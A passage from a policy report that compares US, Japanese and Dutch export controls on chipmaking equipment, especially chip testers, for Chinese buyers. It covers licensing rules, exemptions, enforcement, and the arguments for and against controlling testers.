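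| Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan | One of the 33 countries | 3B993 only |
| Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan | The United States, China or any other country outside the 33 | Almost the whole range |
| Within China | One of the 33 countries | 3B993 only |
| Within China | The United States, China or any other country outside the 33 | Almost the whole range |

The United States is not one of the 33 countries, so the strictest treatment applies to American companies' overseas factories as well as to Chinese sellers. American toolmakers can no longer count on those factories to supply the blacklisted buyers that the rule names. A Japanese company with a factory in Malaysia can still sell those buyers most of the same kinds of equipment.

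### One machine and three sales

Suppose a Japanese company builds a $10 million machine near Tokyo. The machine is on the footnote 5 list, but not in 3B993 or on the advanced equipment list. Its control board has a chip that an American company designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. Controlled US parts account for 5 per cent of the price. The company could sell the machine to a Chinese factory that is not on the Entity List and makes only older kinds of chips. The factory could later resell it to a footnote 5 buyer in China. The table covers both these sales and a direct sale from the Japanese company to that buyer, with each column reading from top to bottom.

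| Question | Japanese maker to ordinary factory | Ordinary factory to footnote 5 buyer | Japanese maker to footnote 5 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the machine of US origin, or is it passing through the United States? | No, continue | No, continue | No, continue |
| Is controlled US content above 25 per cent? | No, continue | No, continue | No, continue |
| Does it contain a chip made with US technology or tools? | Presumably, continue | Presumably, continue | Presumably, continue |
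| Does an equipment rule cover this machine and this buyer? | No, stop | Yes, continue | Yes, continue |
| Is the seller exempt? | Not relevant | No, its parent is Chinese | Yes, it ships from Japan |
| **Result** | **No US licence** | **US licence required** | **No US licence under the footnote 5 rule** |

The ordinary factory needs a licence for the resale because US law treats a change of user within China as a "transfer". Moving the machine from a warehouse to the factory that had ordered it would not count as one. Oddly, the footnote 5 buyer can therefore get the machine from Japan without US permission, but not second-hand from a factory in China.

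The chip's American design hardly matters here, because a chip designed in Japan would have the same effect if the factory that made it used American equipment. If the chip were made in Texas and were on the control list, the zero de minimis threshold would also apply, but so would the exemption for the Japanese seller.

If the machine were on the advanced equipment list, US law would also apply to the first sale, because the rule for that equipment covers every buyer in China. The Japanese maker would be exempt, but the Chinese factory would still need a licence to resell the machine.

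The machine would also be subject to US law, under the ordinary de minimis rule, if controlled US parts made up 30 per cent of its price. The exemptions do not change that. Whether the seller needed a licence would depend on the buyer's Entity List entry. BIS explains that Entity List requirements apply in addition to all others, and that an entry covering "all items subject to the EAR" applies even to goods that are not on the control list.

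### Machines built in China

Legally, the footnote 5 rule also covers some sales of Chinese machines to Chinese buyers. If a toolmaker in Beijing sells a listed machine to a footnote 5 chipmaker in Shanghai, and the machine contains a chip made with US tools, the seller needs a US licence, though no Chinese toolmaker is likely to apply for one.

BIS has more influence over the parts. A separate end-use control requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR and on the US control list if it will help a Chinese company develop or produce chipmaking equipment. The requirement still applies if a company in a third country first builds the American part into a larger component. In December 2024 BIS added equipment under 3B992 to this control, so a Chinese tester maker may be unable to get listed American chips for its machines. The control does not apply to parts that are not on the list or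 that US law does not cover.

### Limits on what Americans may do

These rules don't cover a machine with no US connection, but US law may still restrict the people who sell or repair it. In October 2022, BIS began requiring "US persons" to obtain a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China (BIS 2022). US persons include citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, and companies organised under US law. Support includes shipping a machine, servicing it or helping someone else do either.

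Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, these limits apply only where no other licence requirement covers the activity. The December 2024 rule updated a clause on advanced chipmaking equipment that is not subject to the EAR. Under that clause, a US person needs a licence to support delivering the equipment to China or servicing it there, whoever the buyer is.

In October 2023, BIS narrowed the limits so that they no longer apply to Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. An American engineer at Tokyo Electron can therefore usually help a Chinese customer if the machine itself needs no US licence, but one at a Chinese toolmaker usually can't. As a result, the limits now do more to deprive Chinese companies of experienced staff than to stop allied companies'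 sales.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS's "Affiliates Rule" took effect on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it extended Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by companies on the list. BIS added their stakes together, so the rule would cover a chip factory owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another.

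BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that China in return suspended new restrictions on exports of rare earths and magnets. When the year ran out, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the day that extension took effect, China announced a matching two-month extension of the suspension of its own controls on 16 American companies and other organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) linked this to the latest round of trade talks. Whether the US rule returns now depends on a deal that both sides renew for short periods.

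Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the original suspension would end automatically unless BIS acted. The present one also has a fixed end date. Until then, the list applies only to the companies and addresses on it, according to the law firm Fenwick. Exporters still have to be careful, because BIS treats it as a warning sign if a new customer shares senior managers with a listed company or asks for a machine that the supplier designed for one.

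Reinstating the Affiliates Rule would do little to restrict allied toolmakers. It would increase the number of restricted buyers, but a Japanese company shipping from Japan would still be exempt from the two equipment rules. American companies would lose more sales, because they would need licences to sell to many more Chinese customers.

### How Washington could enforce a claim

American officials can't seize a machine in a Japanese factory or order a Dutch company to cancel a contract. If BIS ended the exemptions, it would have to rely on what foreign companies stand to lose in the United States.

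Fines are the most direct penalty. A civil fine under the Export Control Reform Act can reach twice the value of the sale, so illegally selling a $10 million machine could cost the seller $20 million. Deliberate violations can also lead to criminal prosecution. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling foreign-made hard drives to Huawei without the licence required by the 2020 foreign direct product rule. Seagate is legally based in Ireland but runs much of its business from California, so it would have found it hard to ignore BIS. A company with few American assets or staff would have less reason to pay.

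Cutting off American supplies is a stronger threat. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to it. ASML could not build EUV machines for long without light sources from Cymer, its American subsidiary. Most large toolmakers also rely on American parts or software, and many sell to American chipmakers. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens to use both measures against foreign companies that help others evade its controls on AI chips. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

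BIS is willing to put companies in friendly countries on its Entity List. On 23 November 2026 it added seven in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of them with "Megaspeed" in their names. The Japanese news report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (日本時事新聞, 2026) links the listings to concern about the diversion of advanced chips through Southeast Asia. But the United States can do without those companies much more easily than it can do without ASML or Advantest. If BIS cut ASML off, TSMC, Intel and Samsung would soon have trouble expanding, and so would the American chip designers that depend on them. A threat to list a company would be more believable against a small supplier with competitors elsewhere. Against ASML, Washington would more plausibly threaten to block individual parts or shipments, and try to get the Dutch government to act.

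BIS can also put pressure on suppliers after a sale. Its guidance warns them not to install, upgrade or repair a machine if they have reason to think that an earlier transfer lacked a required licence. In the example above, the Japanese maker could run into trouble if it serviced the machine after the ordinary factory had resold it to the footnote 5 buyer. If US law covers a machine's software and the user is later added to the Entity List, a renewed software key needs a licence even if the original key did not. These measures would have little effect on a buyer that can maintain an old machine without the supplier.

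## Which testers are controlled, and for which buyers

US law classifies almost all testers used on AI chips as lightly controlled items. A Chinese test house that is not on the Entity List can usually import one without a US licence, even one powerful enough to test the largest processors. Advanced chip factories and blacklisted companies face tighter rules because of who they are and how they would use the machine. The United States once required licences for fast digital testers whoever the buyer was, but dropped that control in 2005, partly because it did not consider testers a chokepoint.

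### Where the control list puts testers

The heading of control number 3B002 covers test and inspection equipment for semiconductor devices, but the entry has only three items in the August 2026 version of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*: machines that measure how certain microwave transistors pass and reflect signals, testers for certain microwave chips, and inspection equipment for EUV masks. Only the first two are electrical testers. Base's *ECCN 3B002*, a reference page for exporters, gives national security and regional stability among the reasons for control, so exporters need a licence to send these machines to China.

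Ordinary digital testers fall under 3B992, which covers equipment that can run functional tests on integrated circuits at a "pattern rate" above 20 megahertz, meaning it feeds the chip a new set of ones and zeros more than 20 million times a second. The entry also covers testers that run at 10 to 20 megahertz if they can handle packages with more than 68 terminals. Modern processor testers easily exceed these thresholds. Advantest's fastest 256-channel card for the V93000 runs at 5,000 megabits a second, 250 times the main threshold. But 3B992 is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which affects exports to a few countries such as North Korea and does not by itself require a licence for China. The same is true of 3E991, which covers the technology for using these testers.

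Memory testers are harder to classify. The 3B992 paragraph on digital testers excludes machines "specially designed" for testing memories, an exclusion BIS added in 2005. A machine that tests only memory may therefore fall under 3A992, an equally lightly controlled entry for general electronic test equipment, or under no entry at all. Teradyne's Magnum testers can also test logic, so they probably stay in 3B992. An ordinary Chinese buyer needs no licence in either case. The classification could matter for a company with a footnote 5 listing, because the rule for those buyers covers foreign-made equipment in 3B992 but apparently not in 3A992.

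| Equipment | US classification | Does the item control require a licence for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers for certain microwave transistors and chips | 3B002 | Yes |
| Inspection machines for EUV masks | 3B002 | Yes |
| Digital chip testers | 3B992 | No |
| Testers designed only for memory | Outside the digital tester paragraph of 3B992 | No |
| Ordinary wafer probers for advanced chips | 3B992 | No |
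| Probers that work at or below 4.5 kelvin | 3B904 | Yes |

The last row covers machines that test wafers close to absolute zero, which makers of some quantum computing chips need. BIS requires a licence to send them almost anywhere, although some countries qualify for an exception. This shows that BIS has been willing to place a strict item control on electrical test equipment when it could identify a narrow kind of machine that mattered.

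### Why Washington dropped its control on fast testers

The 2001 version of *Category 3* in the Export Administration Regulations' control list covered digital testers under entry 3B002 if their pattern rate exceeded 333 megahertz, unless they were specially designed to test uncontrolled chips. National security was one of the reasons for control. Exporters could use a licence exception for many countries, but not for China, and the separate exception for civilian buyers in countries such as China did not cover testers.

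BIS's *December 2003 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2004) doubled the threshold to 667 megahertz, effective 29 April 2004, and moved the slower testers to 3B992. On 15 July 2005, BIS removed the control on fast digital testers. Both changes followed decisions by Wassenaar Arrangement members.

BIS gave the reasons in *December 2004 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2005). It did not regard test equipment as a "choke point technology" or a key enabler of chipmaking. Testers made production cheaper and increased output, but did not enable a company to make a particular chip. A country could make chips for military use without them. Manufacturers could also produce the most advanced chips without testing them at full speed on a production tester, or send them to test houses in other countries.

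The same rule kept controls on more advanced lithography machines but relaxed the main thresholds. The wavelength threshold went from below 350 nanometres to below 245, and the smallest-feature threshold went from 350 nanometres to 180. Wassenaar members evidently thought the lithography thresholds were worth updating as the technology improved, but saw no need to keep one for digital testers.

Much of the technical reasoning still holds, since many tests do not need a tester as fast as the chip. But the purpose of the controls has changed. In 2005, BIS generally approved national-security licences for countries such as China if the goods were for civilian use or would not contribute significantly to military power. A military that needs a few hundred special chips can tolerate slow testing and a high reject rate. Since 2022, the US government has also tried to limit the total computing power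 available to Chinese companies, including civilian ones. An input that only lowers costs and increases output matters much more for that purpose.

Packaging has also changed, so finding faults early saves more than it did for the single-die chips of 2005. BIS's 2005 conclusion is therefore weaker evidence today than its wording suggests, although BIS is still right that a poor tester does not stop a factory from making a working chip.

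### Controls on how buyers use a tester

The October 2022 rules added a licence requirement based on which chips a Chinese plant makes. An exporter needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item will help develop or produce chips at a facility that makes advanced-node chips. If the exporter cannot tell whether the plant makes advanced-node chips, the requirement covers a narrower group of products, which includes test equipment. A 3B992 tester can therefore require a licence even if its classification alone would not require one.

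Testing normally counts as a stage of production under the EAR. But for the advanced-node rule, BIS excludes "back-end steps" such as assembly, testing and packaging if they do not change the chip's technology level. Running electrical patterns through a processor does not change that level. A test house that receives finished wafers from an advanced factory can therefore buy an American tester without needing a licence under that rule, even if the exporter knows which factory made the wafers.

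The exclusion is less clear inside the factory. Wafer acceptance testing, which checks the manufacturing process, is closer to fabrication than to back-end work. Engineers also use production testers to find faults in the first samples of a chip. The EAR count testing prototypes as "development", but the exclusion covers only "production". An exporter selling a tester to an advanced fab for either purpose would have good reason to apply for a licence. If the fab wanted the same machine only to sort finished dies, the exporter would have a stronger claim to the exclusion.

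Since June 2020, a separate control has required exporters to get a licence to send 3B992 equipment to China for military use or to a military user. An exporter could therefore sell a test house a machine for testing phone processors without this licence, but would need one if it knew the same machine would test chips for a missile.

### Controls on Huawei and the companies that test its chips

When a buyer's Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR, even a lightly controlled tester that is subject to the EAR needs a license. Huawei and its listed affiliates are the clearest case. They are subject to the footnote 1 rule, which BIS wrote in 2020 to cover certain foreign-made goods with a connection to US technology. That rule is separate from the December 2024 rule for footnote 5 companies.

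The footnote 1 rule can also affect companies that are not on the list. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* explains that the rule can apply if a foreign-made item will help produce a part that a footnote 1 company makes, buys or orders. Suppose a Japanese supplier sells a tester to an unlisted Chinese test house and knows that the machine will test Huawei's AI processors. If the tester has the required connection to US technology, the supplier needs a US licence even though Huawei is not buying the machine. The supplier's knowledge is crucial because a tester ordered for phone chips could later test AI processors if its interface board is changed.

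In 2020 guidance on the same rule, *General Prohibition No. 3*, BIS included testing equipment among the machines "essential" to production. The guidance defined when a factory's use of American equipment brought a foreign-made chip under US law, so it need not contradict BIS's 2005 view that testers were not a key enabler. It is evidence that BIS wanted broad jurisdiction, but it does not establish that China would struggle to replace a tester.

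Existing machines face somewhat looser controls. In answers to exporters' questions, BIS said the footnote 1 rule did not require a licence to service an item lawfully exported before August 2020. A replacement part for equipment at a footnote 1 company might still need one. A supplier might therefore be able to adjust an old tester at Huawei without a licence but need one to replace a failed card.

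"Huawei-linked" is also a looser term than the law uses. A listed affiliate faces the restrictions above. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, an unlisted company with ties to Huawei does not automatically face them, even if a listed company owns it. The exporter still has to consider whether the tester will end up with Huawei or help make parts for it.

### Teradyne and Advantest under the rules

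Teradyne told investors in its annual report for 2022 that the October 2022 rules restricted sales in China of testers for certain advanced semiconductors. It expected the rules to affect its sales to some Chinese companies and its own manufacturing and development in China. This warning is consistent with controls on particular uses and buyers, and does not mean that Teradyne needed a licence to sell testers to every Chinese customer.

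Because Teradyne is an American company, it needs a licence to sell a footnote 5 buyer a 3B992 tester that has the required US connection, even if the tester ships from Teradyne's contract manufacturer in Malaysia. Advantest needs no licence under that rule, whether it ships from Japan, Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan.

Japan's own list does not close this gap. The 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that Japan added in July 2023 include machines for inspecting EUV masks, but not ordinary electrical testers such as the V93000. Advantest therefore faces no general item control when it sells one to a civilian Chinese buyer. It has less freedom to sell to Huawei, because the footnote 1 rule has no exemption for shipments from Japan.

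The V93000's German engineering brings it under few additional export controls. The European Union bases its control list on the Wassenaar list, which no longer includes fast digital testers. EU law also has no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so a machine shipped from Asia does not need a German licence merely because engineers in Böblingen designed it. If Advantest exported an unlisted tester from Germany, the authorities there could require a licence if it were intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. That power is much narrower than a licence requirement for every advanced tester going to China.

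The table compares a tester that Teradyne exports from the United States with one that Advantest ships from Japan. The comparison covers only digital testers that are not for military use.

| Chinese buyer | Teradyne tester | Advantest tester |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test house, not listed and not testing Huawei chips | No US licence for back-end testing | No US licence |
| Advanced fab, not listed | Licence for chip development or fabrication, but probably not for back-end testing alone | Usually no US licence |
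| Advanced fab with a footnote 5 listing | Licence | No licence under the footnote 5 rule |
| Huawei or an affiliate with a footnote 1 listing | Licence | Licence if the tester has the US connection the rule requires |

The difference between the two suppliers is largest for the footnote 5 fab and almost absent for the ordinary test house, even though the test house may test the same advanced chips. A fab that sends its wafers to an unlisted test house can benefit from a machine it could not easily import. The exporter must not knowingly help a listed company evade the rules, but it may know little about which customers will use a shared tester years later.

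### The case for a control on testers

An item control would deal with this problem directly, because exporters would need a licence to sell a suitable tester to any buyer. Test houses are hard to police through end-use rules because they work for many customers, switch between jobs often and can move a tester from phone processors to AI processors. A licence could require the buyer to report where the tester is and which kinds of chips it tests. Even if officials approved most applications, they would learn more about China's testing capacity than they can from sales totals.

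Advanced testers come from so few suppliers that Japan and the United States could together control most of the machines. A control would be most effective if they adopted it before Huafeng and its rivals deliver better machines in large numbers.

HBM strengthens the argument, because China needs far more testers for memory than for AI processors. Yet the paragraph on digital testers in 3B992 excludes memory-only machines, so the list now seems poorly matched to the main shortage in Chinese AI chip production. A control on testers that can run HBM's final performance tests would correct this. It would also be less disruptive than a ban on all memory testers, since makers of simpler memory could still buy slower testers.

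BIS has other ways to control the work of test houses. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks to help foundries and outside test companies comply with the rules on advanced chips. These checks cover chips and customers, so they complement a control on testers. They can help stop a Chinese designer from getting restricted processors through a foreign manufacturer, but they are less useful when the designer, fab and test house are all in China.

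### The case against it

China already has many testers and needs relatively few for its AI processors. A control that left older testers in place would seriously reduce output only if it had a large effect on maintenance or performance.

Officials would also struggle to define which testers to control. Reviving the 667-megahertz threshold would leave out capable machines, because many scan patterns load at only about 100 megahertz. A tester too slow to fall under even the 2001 control could still do much of the testing on a modern processor. The threshold would also cover machines that test ordinary communications chips. Huafeng was already developing an 800-megabit module in 2025, so the old limit would be within Chinese suppliers' reach.

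Power might be a better measure than speed, because a processor that draws 1,250 amperes needs much larger power supplies than a small controller does. But a limit on total current could also cover testers that test many smaller chips at once. Testing 32 laptop processors side by side, at 40 amperes each, takes 1,280 amperes. A more precise rule could cover the current available to a single chip, together with the number of high-speed channels. BIS would then have to prevent buyers from combining several smaller supplies to get around the limit.

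Because testers are modular, the rule would have to cover parts as well. Otherwise, a Chinese company could import an ordinary test head and add powerful cards later, or upgrade one it already owned. The current 3B992 entry includes specially designed parts and accessories, so BIS has a legal model for this. A control on the cards could work better than one on whole machines, since it would affect upgrades while leaving many ordinary testers alone. But it would lead to more licence applications and require inspectors to check what was inside each machine.

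System-level testers would need a separate definition, because a rule based on channel count would leave them out. A broad rule on equipment that powers and cools chips might include ordinary laboratory hardware. China could probably build many of these systems anyway, so controlling them would add a lot of work for little benefit.

The larger difficulty is that if only the United States adopted the control, Teradyne would lose sales to Advantest, which already supplies most of the relevant machines. The US government could try to extend its rules to Japan, but it would then be asking Japan to restrict a Japanese company over equipment that both governments had agreed to remove from the control list. It would also have to persuade Japan that the conclusion reached in 2005 no longer fits AI chips.

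A narrower option would be to remove the back-end exclusion only for test houses working on advanced-node chips made for Chinese companies. Exporters could still supply test houses that handle only ordinary chips. The rule would still depend on what exporters knew about their customers, and it would not cover an Advantest machine outside US jurisdiction. But it would target the work that concerns Washington, and BIS could adopt it without first deciding how fast or powerful a tester must be to be controlled.

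On balance, there is a better case for joint licensing of high-current cards and advanced HBM testers than for a ban on all fast testers. Licensing could help officials track new capacity and might delay China's memory expansion. However, a tester control would probably not stop China from making AI processors, unless many of the testers already in China turn out to be unsuitable for large processors.

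## What Japan and the Netherlands control

The US equipment rules exempt shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, so those countries' own laws largely determine which of their machines can go to China. Both governments have required licences for advanced chipmaking machines since 2023, and their lists have grown more alike. Their controls depend mainly on the type of machine. The United States also has rules on who buys a machine, what the buyer makes with it and who repairs it, but neither ally has adopted equivalent rules for chipmaking.

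### From COCOM to the 2023 understanding

During the Cold War, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and other allies agreed through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, on goods to withhold from communist countries. Any member could block another's request for an exception, so Washington had a veto over many Dutch and Japanese sales. COCOM closed in 1994, and the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar members agree on a common list of controlled goods, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

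Adding an item to the Wassenaar list requires the consent of every member, including Russia. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, members can usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Under its founding document, the arrangement also "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Wassenaar was therefore a poor place to seek controls on China, even without a Russian veto.

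The US rules of October 2022 went well beyond the Wassenaar list, so American companies faced restrictions that their foreign competitors did not. In early 2023 Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with the United States that they would add their own controls. The three governments published no joint text, and outsiders know the deal mainly from press reports and the rules that followed.

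Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that under the deal Japan and the Netherlands would not restrict their citizens' work at advanced Chinese factories, create an equivalent of the Entity List, or specifically control supplies to Chinese toolmakers. He concluded that their companies could still sell goods and services that American companies could not.

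The two governments announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese rules took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese buyers used the delay to buy more equipment. A *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

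Like-minded governments have since tried to coordinate informally, an approach some call "Wassenaar minus one". American capacity for this work has shrunk, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has limited travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost officials who negotiated earlier deals. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026. However, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed the pact on a trip to Washington during which he also lobbied against tighter US limits on ASML.

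### Japan's 23 categories

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 lets the government require permission to export goods, and Article 25 does the same for technology. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the technical details in an ordinance, so it can add a machine to the controls without a new law.

METI added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export controls on 23 May 2023, effective 23 July. METI's summary of the change (2023) lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for annealing (heating the wafer) and one for inspection.

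CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out that Japan's controls apply to every destination. According to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a briefing from a Japanese trade-security body, the minister said Japan wanted to prevent military use of advanced chips and to supplement the Wassenaar list, and that it had considered other countries' controls.

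Japanese exporters need individual permission to ship to China but can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). METI normally screens each transaction separately, but Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* explains that an exporter with a good internal compliance system can apply for a "bulk licence" covering a defined range of sales. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

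METI has revised the list several times:

- **8 September 2024:** METI narrowed its control on immersion lithography and adjusted several deposition categories. It also added electron microscopes suited to copying chip designs, and technology for making gate-all-around transistors, a newer design used in the most advanced chips.
- **28 May 2025:** METI added machines that find defects on wafers or measure overlay, more deposition and etching machines, imprint lithography (which stamps a pattern instead of projecting it) and equipment that upgrades immersion machines. It also began to control advanced AI chips.
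- **14 February 2026:** METI added three more categories, none of them chipmaking machines.

The 2025 revision could directly affect AI memory. According to METI's slides on the revision (2025), one new category covers machines that etch deep holes for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link the layers of an HBM stack. Requiring licences for these machines gives Japan some control over China's HBM production, even though Japan does not restrict exports of ordinary memory testers.

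### The Dutch rules

The Netherlands controls exports under the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, which contains a common control list. Article 9 lets a member state control goods that are not on the list for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch decree lets the trade minister ban such exports or require a licence for them. The official texts show that both the Netherlands and Japan have controlled goods outside the Wassenaar list on their own, although CSIS says that neither can.

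The Dutch government published its first rule in the official gazette on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) covers certain immersion lithography machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, the thin protective films for EUV masks, and the equipment for making those films. The Netherlands already required a licence for EUV machines.

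The rule identifies immersion machines by resolution and overlay. It calculates resolution with the usual lithography formula, setting k1 at its physical minimum:

0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture ≤ 45 nanometres

At a wavelength of 193 nanometres, a machine meets the resolution condition if its numerical aperture is at least 1.07. Dry machines fail this condition because the numerical aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1, while ASML's immersion lenses reach 1.35. The overlay condition covers only machines that can align two layers to within 1.50 nanometres, which separates newer immersion machines from older ones. The legal measure of overlay is the error when the same machine prints both layers. Using two machines produces a larger error, so published overlay figures may not match the legal measure.

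The gazette gives no model numbers, but ASML identified the machines covered in 2023 as its NXT:2000i and later immersion models. On 7 September 2024, the Dutch government extended the rule to machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which ASML identified as the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The Dutch foreign ministry said, in a statement that Computable quoted, that chipmakers could combine these machines with technology from other countries to make advanced chips. Multiple patterning is one way to make advanced chips with these machines.

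Japan changed its own threshold a day later:

| In force from | Country | Immersion machines that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | All, whatever their overlay |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Overlay of 2.40 nm or less |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Overlay of 2.4 nm or less |

Japan started with a wider control than the Netherlands and loosened it, while the Netherlands tightened its own. In its slides on the 2024 changes, METI gives a "level playing field" as a reason for revising the thresholds. The US rules also gave the Dutch government a reason to act, because the zero de minimis threshold for certain immersion machines does not apply once the exporting country controls them. By listing its older machines, the Netherlands regained more of the decisions about their export.

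A third rule, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It added more deposition and cleaning equipment, software that optimises lithography masks, and upgrades that raise an immersion machine's output by at least 1 per cent. It also covers inspection and metrology machines, listed under "test equipment", but that entry does not include electrical testers.

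The Dutch and Japanese inspection rules are almost identical. Both cover machines that use certain kinds of light or electron beams to find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, and certain machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres. The Japanese rules took effect eight weeks after the Dutch ones. The exact match in thresholds is good evidence that officials were still coordinating in 2025, even without a public agreement.

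Since 15 November 2025, the newer immersion machines and some deposition equipment have been on the EU's common list. Older immersion machines and inspection equipment remain under Dutch national rules, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). Moving a machine within the EU does not count as an export, so a company that moved an older immersion machine to Germany and later shipped it from there to China might not need a Dutch licence. Germany could prevent this by adopting the Dutch control, but the Dutch government told parliament that other member states might not do so quickly, because few countries have such equipment (Tweede Kamer).

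### How the Netherlands decides on a licence

An exporter applies for a licence through Dutch customs and must name the recipient, the end user and the final destination. Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. The minister can attach conditions to the licence, and can revoke it if the exporter breaks them, if the application was inaccurate, or if foreign or security policy requires it. In January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for some of its newer immersion machines, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

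The Dutch government presents these rules as licensing, not prohibition. It called the policy "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), it said that officials would assess each application separately, "so this is not an export ban".

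Dutch officials expected few licence applications under the 2023 rule, forecasting 24 at the start and 20 a year after that. For the older immersion machines, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) forecast nine applications at first and then five a year. These forecasts are a poor guide to how many machines leave the country, because one licence can cover several shipments.

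### The three systems compared

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Advanced fabrication and inspection machines; lighter controls on testers and other equipment | 23 categories from 2023, plus later additions; no ordinary testers | EU list plus national controls on older immersion, deposition, cleaning and inspection machines; no ordinary testers |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including many Chinese chip companies | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | No equivalent of the Entity List |
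| End-use rules | Cover advanced-node chips and Chinese toolmaking, as well as weapons | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Equivalent of the US-person limits | Yes, for advanced chipmaking in China | None for chipmaking | None for chipmaking |
| Servicing | American toolmakers largely barred from advanced Chinese factories | Allowed, but some parts and software need a licence | Allowed, but some parts, software and know-how need a licence |
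| Published denial policy for China | Yes, often a presumption of denial | None | None; case-by-case review |

The systems differ most over machines that are not on the lists. Suppose an advanced Chinese factory orders an older immersion machine and a simple deposition machine outside the Dutch controls from a Dutch company. The Dutch government can refuse a licence for the immersion machine if it distrusts the factory. The company can ship the deposition machine without a licence, unless officials have grounds to use their powers over military exports. An American company would need a licence for both, because the US end-use rule depends on what the factory makes.

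### Why a ban on a named factory is harder

Article 9 of the EU regulation lets the Dutch government control exports by type of good, not by company. To block all sales to a Chinese chipmaker, the Netherlands would probably need EU sanctions, which require the agreement of every member state. In answers to parliament, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said EU law is the "leading" framework and makes Dutch policy country-neutral and case by case (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026)).

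Japan has a list of foreign end users, but it covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military activities. CSIS found no allied government that had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies as the United States has.

In October 2022 BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, which allowed it to restrict US persons. Japan and the Netherlands also have rules on helping with such weapons, but they do not treat help with advanced chipmaking as falling under those rules.

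A Japanese court case suggests why METI might hesitate to read its rules broadly. The Tokyo High Court considered what "sterilise" meant in a control on spray dryers, which can help produce biological weapons. It held that it was reasonable to follow the meaning agreed in the Australia Group, the international body for chemical and biological controls. METI then rewrote the ordinance to match that meaning (METI 2025). Japan's rules on help with weapons of mass destruction also originate in international agreements, so a court might not accept a reading that extended them to advanced chipmaking.

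Both governments have considerable power that they do not use. The Dutch minister could ban exports of the nationally controlled machines outright, or refuse every application to export them to an advanced Chinese factory. METI could do much the same through its licensing decisions, and either government could add machines to its list. Japan has singled out a country before. In 2019 it removed South Korea from its list of trusted trade partners and required individual licences to export several chipmaking chemicals there.

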